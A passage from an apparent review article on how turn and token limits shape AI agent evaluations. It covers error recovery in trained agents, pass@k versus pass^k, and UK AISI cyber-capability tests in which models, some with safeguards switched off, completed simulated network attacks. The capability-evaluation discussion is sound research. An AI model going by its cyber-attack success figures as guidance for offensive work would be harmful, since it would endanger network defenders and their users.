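The trained agent is never ahead with a quarter of the turns, but always is with half or more. The individual scores have no error margins, but eight comparisons with the same pattern are unlikely to be noise. Tasks that are impossible in so few turns do not explain the pattern either, because every turn in DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL is a complete submission, so an agent could in principle solve each task in one turn.

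Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to recovery from errors. They put both 4B agents in the same situations partway through a task and compared their next actions. The trained agent chose the better action in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in DeepCoder-MT. Directly after an error, these shares rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. When both agents continued from the same errors in FrozenLake, the trained one completed the task 51.3% of the time and the base model 38.6%. Recovering from an error uses up turns, so an agent that is better at it needs a generous turn limit to benefit.

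The reversal at tight limits also depends on how the agents are trained. The agents in these experiments were told how many turns they had left, but standard training always gave them the maximum. When Zhu and colleagues randomly varied the limit during training between 10% and 100% of the maximum, the 8B model's pass@8 on DeepCoder-MT at the tightest test limit rose from 31.5% to 45.5%, above the base model's 42.8%. With all ten turns, it scored 66.8%, about the same as with standard training. Conversely, Zavidnyi and colleagues had found that models trained under a tight token limit lost their advantage under a loose one.

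### Whether the tasks explain the difference

Trained agents are ahead at large k in both studies, but the effect of the turn limit differs. On bridge questions, the trained agent's lead at k = 64 hardly changes between one search and five. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the lead appears only when the agents have enough turns.

The tasks probably account for part of this. Two searches are enough for most HotPotQA questions, so a third or fifth adds little for either agent. A search also returns a paragraph without indicating whether the agent is on the right track, whereas a failed test or an error message reveals a mistake that the agent can correct on the next turn.

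*Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares separate attempts with a single agent that revises its work after feedback, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. The revising agent solved fewer tasks than separate attempts with 1,000 tokens (57.8% versus 80.0%), but more with 5,000 tokens (93.3% versus 77.8%).

Feedback might also explain the disagreement with Yue and colleagues, who saw base models overtake trained ones in programming when each attempt was a single answer. DeepCoder-MT also tests programming but lets the agent revise its program, and there the trained agents stayed ahead. However, the studies also used different base models, amounts of training and prompts, and nobody has run both kinds of task with the same agents. Some of Yue and colleagues' crossovers appeared only after hundreds of attempts, so one could also have occurred beyond the limit of k = 128.

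An attempt with several turns can also include several submissions. Eight attempts at DeepCoder-MT with ten turns each allow up to 80 submissions, most of them informed by earlier test results. An agent's pass@8 is therefore not comparable with the pass@8 of a model that submits eight single answers.

### Dangerous capabilities and small budgets

Governments and developers use agent tests to judge whether a model could, for example, break into a computer network without help. A success shows that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, but failures may only mean that the attempts were too few or too short. Five failures in five attempts are compatible with a pass rate of up to 45%.

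The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to measure how the token limit affects agents' success on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, they needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

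A low token limit reduces measured success most on the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who set the limit at 10 million would have recorded only failures, however many attempts each model made.

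The token limit also changes estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with 80% reliability. For the most advanced models, AISI estimates a horizon of about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The horizon grows about 60% faster from model to model at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

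AISI nevertheless kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens for some of its comparisons, because without it the models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon. The limit is sensible for tracking progress on a fixed scale, but the resulting scores understate what the models can do.

### When more tokens help

A larger token budget helps more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks.

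| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Extended budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

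The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample has only 12 problems. The usual budgets for software tasks were already large, which helps explain the small gains on those tasks.

Part of the gain comes from submitting more answers rather than working longer. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was correct, so a single attempt already resembles pass@k with a large k. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it was not.

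How failed attempts end suggests whether a higher token limit would help, much as the truncation rate does for single answers. When models received feedback, only about 1% of failed attempts on SWE-Bench Pro ran out of tokens. The rest ended because the model kept repeating the same answer. On TerminalBench, 39% of failures ran out of tokens, so those scores are weaker evidence of what the models cannot do.

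McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, at the same total number of tokens. With the full budget, ten attempts raised the average success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Splitting the budget helped on FrontierMath only above about 9 million tokens in total, and three of the newer models did better with one long attempt even at 10 million. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) similarly reports that a longer session at first improves faster than independent attempts would, and later more slowly. An evaluator who tries only one way of dividing the budget can therefore miss successes.

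### Counting rare successes

McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if at least two of five attempts succeed, which guards against lucky successes. They measure reliability separately, as the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks. Newer models improved on both measures on most benchmarks. But the two-success rule often misses tasks that a model solves only some of the time. A task with a 10% pass rate meets it 8% of the time, and one with a 30% pass rate meets it 47% of the time. In a cybersecurity task where the agent has to find a secret string, a lucky guess is very unlikely, so a single success is strong evidence that the model can solve the task.

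The right measure depends on who relies on the result. Milletarì and Kundu contrast pass@k with pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent with a pass rate of 30% succeeds at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time, but succeeds in all ten less than once in 100,000 times. That agent would be useless to a company that needs consistent results, but could be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is not fully true in the real world, since a failed attack may alert the defenders.

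Ruling out rare successes is not prohibitively expensive. In the tests with Irregular, AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt at the limit of 50 million tokens. Putting a 95% upper bound of 5% on a pass rate takes 59 attempts, all failures, which would cost about $590 per task at that price. This bound would apply only to that token limit and to the software through which the model acts.

A conclusion about one model can also become outdated quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2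 Astra, which puts its pass rate under those conditions above 78% with 95% confidence.
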